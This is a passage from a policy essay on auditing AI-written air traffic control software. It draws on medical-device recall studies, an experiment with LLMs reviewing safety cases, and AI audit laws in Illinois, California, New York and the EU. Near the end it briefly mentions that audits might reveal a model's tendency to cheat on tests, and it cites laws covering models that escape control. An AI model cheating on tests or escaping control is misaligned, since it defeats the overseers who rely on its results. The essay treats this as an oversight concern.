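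A plan for air traffic forecasting software might let the supplier retrain it every month on records from the same sources, provided each new version passed the same tests, including a separate one for storms. The supplier would need fresh approval to add a data source or use the software to advise controllers on aircraft separation. A plan might also have alerted the FAA to the change to MCAS, the software in the two 737 MAX crashes. If the FAA had agreed to a plan that covered only high-speed flight, Boeing would have had to go back to the FAA before extending the software to low speeds.

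Few manufacturers use these plans so far. RAPS's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* describes a research letter covering 2023 to 2025, which found that most makers of AI devices had no plan and called this a "missed opportunity". One likely reason is that a plan works only for changes the maker can foresee. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*, which examines a proposal to introduce the plans for medical devices in the European Union, notes that makers of innovative AI devices often cannot foresee such changes. The EU's AI Act already requires no new assessment for changes that a provider defined in advance, but *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act does not specify how much detail the provider must give.

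Changes to a system are even harder to predict when AI writes the code. A supplier can say in advance how it will retrain a forecasting model, but probably not which functions it will want to rewrite later. It could promise that the AI will change only certain files, and an auditor could check this in seconds. The auditor would still have to consider whether a change in one file affects how another behaves.

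### What recalls show

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 AI devices with the FDA's recall records. Manufacturers had issued 182 recalls for 60 of the devices. Of these recalls, 43.4% came within a year of clearance, about double the rate for all devices that the FDA cleared by the same route. More than half of the recalls were still unresolved when the study ended, including 20 that had been open for more than three years.

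Recalls seem to peak early partly because many of the devices were new and had not had time for a late recall. But Lee and colleagues also used a method that accounts for this to estimate the share of devices that would go a given time without a recall.

| Time since clearance | Share never recalled | Newly recalled, per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 96.6% | 3.4% |
| 3 years | 93.5% | About 1.6% |
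| 5 years | 91.8% | About 0.9% |

The risk in the first year was still about twice as high as in the next two years and four times as high as in the two after that. Auditors therefore have reason to check new systems most closely in their first year. If major updates carry a similar early risk, which the study did not examine, auditors would also have reason to treat them as new systems.

Devices without reported clinical validation, meaning tests on real patients or their data, had 2.8 times the odds of a recall after adjustment for the type of company and some other differences. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in 903 devices from the FDA's list. Manufacturers had recalled 7.8% of the devices that had no clinical study and 2.6% of those that had one, but much of the difference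 disappeared when Ren and colleagues adjusted for other features. They estimated that a typical device with no reported problems had a 4.9% risk of recall within a year if it had no clinical study and a 3.7% risk if it had one, with margins of error wide enough for the true difference to be zero.

The two studies cover many of the same devices, so they do not independently confirm each other. Recalls are also an imperfect measure of safety, because a company must notice a fault before it can recall a device. Publicly traded companies made about half of the devices in Lee's study but accounted for 92% of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push these companies to launch too early. Large companies may also sell more devices and hear more complaints. Neither study compared devices with and without a change plan, so the recall figures cannot show whether the plans are safe.

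Ren found that the most commonly reported problems with recalled devices were in how people used them, slightly ahead of problems with the software itself. An audit of an air traffic tool should therefore include watching traffic managers use it.

Lee and colleagues propose clearances that expire unless the manufacturer supplies confirming data. An expiry date would suit tools like SMART well because it would put the burden of proof on the operator who wants to keep the tool rather than on its critics.

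### Using AI to speed up the reviews

To keep up with ten releases a week with only four reviews open at a time, a regulator would have to finish each review in two working days instead of four weeks. Using AI to speed up the reading may not be enough. If reading takes half of each review, and testing and interviews take the rest, an AI that read instantly would only shorten the review from four weeks to two.

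Safety cases are an obvious place to try using language models as reviewers. Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (*LLMs as Judges*, 2025) note that the safety case for an air traffic control system can run to more than 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents. They asked four language models to review four safety cases, including one for a pump that gives patients pain relief. Each model judged each case on four criteria, such as whether the argument was understandable. The models repeated each judgment five times under each of three styles of instruction, producing 960 reviews in total.

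Some of the reviews were good. The safety case for the pump included no evidence for its claim that the makers had dealt with the danger of overdose. The model DeepSeek-R1 flagged this and suggested adding test results or a hazard analysis. The reviews were also much more informative when the instructions set out the steps to follow.

But all four models sometimes invented things, such as references to parts of a safety case that did not exist. They also missed simple errors. When told to list every duplicated label, they did not always find them all, although a few lines of ordinary code could have.

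Agreement between the models was also low. Their average scores for the safety cases were similar, but nine of the twelve agreement results were below zero and the highest was 0.15, on a scale where 1 means full agreement and 0 means no more than chance would produce. These results probably exaggerate the disagreement, because the measure tends to be low when most scores are close together, and there were only four safety cases. Still, a regulator could not rely on one model's score when another model might well give a different one.

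The experiment's main weakness is that nobody had a complete list of the flaws in the four safety cases, so it could not measure what share the models found. Instead, one of the researchers rated how informative, accurate and useful the reviews were. The models are also old, and newer ones would probably do better. Yu and colleagues concluded that models could assist human reviewers but not replace them.

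Regulators have old safety documents whose flaws came to light later, which these researchers lacked. A regulator could give a model the safety documents for a system that failed in service and see whether the model finds what the original reviewers missed. The regulator should choose a failure that never made the news, since a model would recognise a well-known case like the 737 MAX from its training data.

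Until such trials show good results, regulators could use AI for tasks where a mistake does little harm. A model can list the differences between two versions of a safety case, find claims with no evidence, or pick out the most unusual hour in a month of logs. A false alarm wastes some of an engineer's time, but if a model wrongly exempts a release from further review, nobody may notice until the release fails.

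### Who should do the auditing

Several kinds of body could do this work, and each is strong where another is weak.

| Body | Independence | Skill | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator's own specialists | High, unless the regulator also runs the system | Limited by pay and numbers | Fast, if there are enough of them |
| Public research centre | High towards suppliers, lower towards the government | Deep in its field | Usually months |
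| Accredited private auditor | Weak if the audited company chooses and pays | Could grow quickly | Regular, for example yearly |
| Accident investigator | High | Deep, often with the maker's help | Often a year or more, and only after a failure |
| Evaluator inside the company | Depends on who pays and who can end the arrangement | Sees the most | Days |

A regulator's own specialists have a large advantage because they can have both legal access and the power to stop a release. Their weakness is that there are few of them, as in the small teams that oversaw Britain's air traffic provider and Boeing. A regulator can't employ an expert in everything, but it can realistically aim for a small team that knows enough to commission outside work and judge the result.

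MITRE, a non-profit company, runs research centres for the US government, including one for the FAA. Federal purchasing rules can give such centres access to suppliers' confidential data that ordinary contractors don't get. The rules also stop the centres from competing with private companies for other government work, so a supplier has less to fear from showing MITRE its code. But MITRE has long helped the FAA develop air traffic systems, so it could end up auditing its own advice. NASA had no such history with Toyota, but its study shows that even an excellent public laboratory depends on what the manufacturer hands over.

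*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) makes the fullest case for private auditors, though it is about AI developers, not air traffic control. It argues that governments alone may lack the skill and agility to do the auditing. It proposes four levels of assurance and recommends the lowest as the starting point for advanced AI, with the second as an early goal for the leading companies. Auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level, and the paper says the top two levels are not yet feasible. A private audit of an AI developer therefore still depends partly on trusting the developer.

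Several of the authors work for organisations that evaluate AI models, so they might benefit if more companies had to commission audits. But they take the problem of payment seriously, and call for auditors to disclose financial ties, for waiting periods when people move between auditors and companies, and for a public body to audit the auditors, as one already does for the firms that audit US listed companies.

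The Illinois Act forbids a developer from tying an auditor's pay to the audit's result, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. But the developer still hires an auditor every year, and an auditor who writes a harsh report may not get the next contract. Illinois could fix this by choosing the auditor itself and paying them from the fees it already collects.

The little evidence from medicine about private reviewers is inconclusive. The FDA lets accredited companies review some devices in its place, and Ren and colleagues found that manufacturers had recalled 5.5% of the devices eligible for this and 4.1% of the others. After adjustment for other features, eligible devices appeared less likely to be recalled, but the margin of error was wide. Private companies also may not have reviewed all the eligible devices.

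Accident investigators, such as the US National Transportation Safety Board, are independent of both the company and the regulator, so they can criticise both. But they start only after something has gone wrong, and most cannot order anyone to change anything. They are also slow compared with the pace of AI-built software. The inquiry into the British outage took more than 14 months. A supplier with weekly releases would have issued about 60 new versions in that time, so investigators would need the supplier to keep a working copy of every version.

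Evaluators who work inside a company could see a release before it goes out. According to the news agency ANI, Anthropic committed in September 2026 to hosting outside evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive promised to do the same. The METR team that investigated OpenAI's agents got fuller records on its last visit, which suggests that staying longer helps, but it was there only at OpenAI's invitation. Evaluators who share an office with the engineers they assess may also start to think like them. A regulator could reduce these problems by appointing and paying the evaluators, moving them to another company every year or two, and letting them publish.

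For air traffic control, the best arrangement is probably a small team of public specialists who can freeze releases and hire research centres or private companies for larger studies. In Britain the team could be part of the aviation regulator. In the United States it should be outside the FAA, because the FAA runs air traffic control and would otherwise be auditing its own service.

### What the law requires so far

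| Measure | Whom it covers | Independent audits |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois's Act | Developers of the largest AI models | Every year from 2028 |
| California's law on frontier AI | Developers of the largest AI models | None |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Developers of the largest AI models | None |
| EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models | Developers of such models | None every year, but the European Commission can evaluate a model |
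| White House accord of September 2026 | Six technology companies that signed it | An outside auditor, but only voluntarily |

Illinois was the first US state to require independent audits of AI developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The requirement applies to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that the requirement starts in 2028, which leaves about a year and a half to build the skills needed for the audits.

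The Illinois auditor mainly checks whether the developer has followed the Act's safety requirements, including the developer's own published safety framework. The Act lists the subjects the framework must cover but lets the developer set the thresholds, so a company with an undemanding framework could pass. The Act also lets the developer black out trade secrets and security details in the copy of the report it sends to state officials. Brundage and colleagues would have some regulators see the full text.

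The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine notes in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) that neither California nor New York requires independent audits, and that New York's law does not protect whistleblowers. Two California bills from 2025 proposed parts of an auditing system. As introduced, AB 1405 would have created a public register of AI auditors, and SB 813 would have had the state approve private bodies to certify AI systems.

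The European Union has stronger powers over developers of general-purpose models. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents from them, evaluate their models itself or through independent experts, and order them to restrict or withdraw a model. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The White House accord has no legal force, and the Associated Press reported that companies had agreed in it to "self-police" their development of AI.

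None of these measures requires anyone to audit the software that a supplier builds with an AI model. Suppose a large model writes a faulty collision alarm, and two airliners collide, killing 300 people. The Illinois Act counts a risk as catastrophic if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, but only when the model helps to make a weapon of mass destruction, escapes control, or commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. An ordinary programming mistake meets none of these conditions, so the developer's auditor would have no duty to look for it.

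Audits of developers could still help an aviation regulator indirectly, for example by revealing that a model tends to cheat on tests. But aviation authorities remain responsible for overseeing the code, and their rules for AI are unfinished. The FAA could act sooner through its contracts. Before signing one for the common automation platform, which controllers will use to keep aircraft apart, it could require the supplier to hand over copies of all logs and code, maintain a replica of the system for outside auditors, and keep the previous version ready to run.
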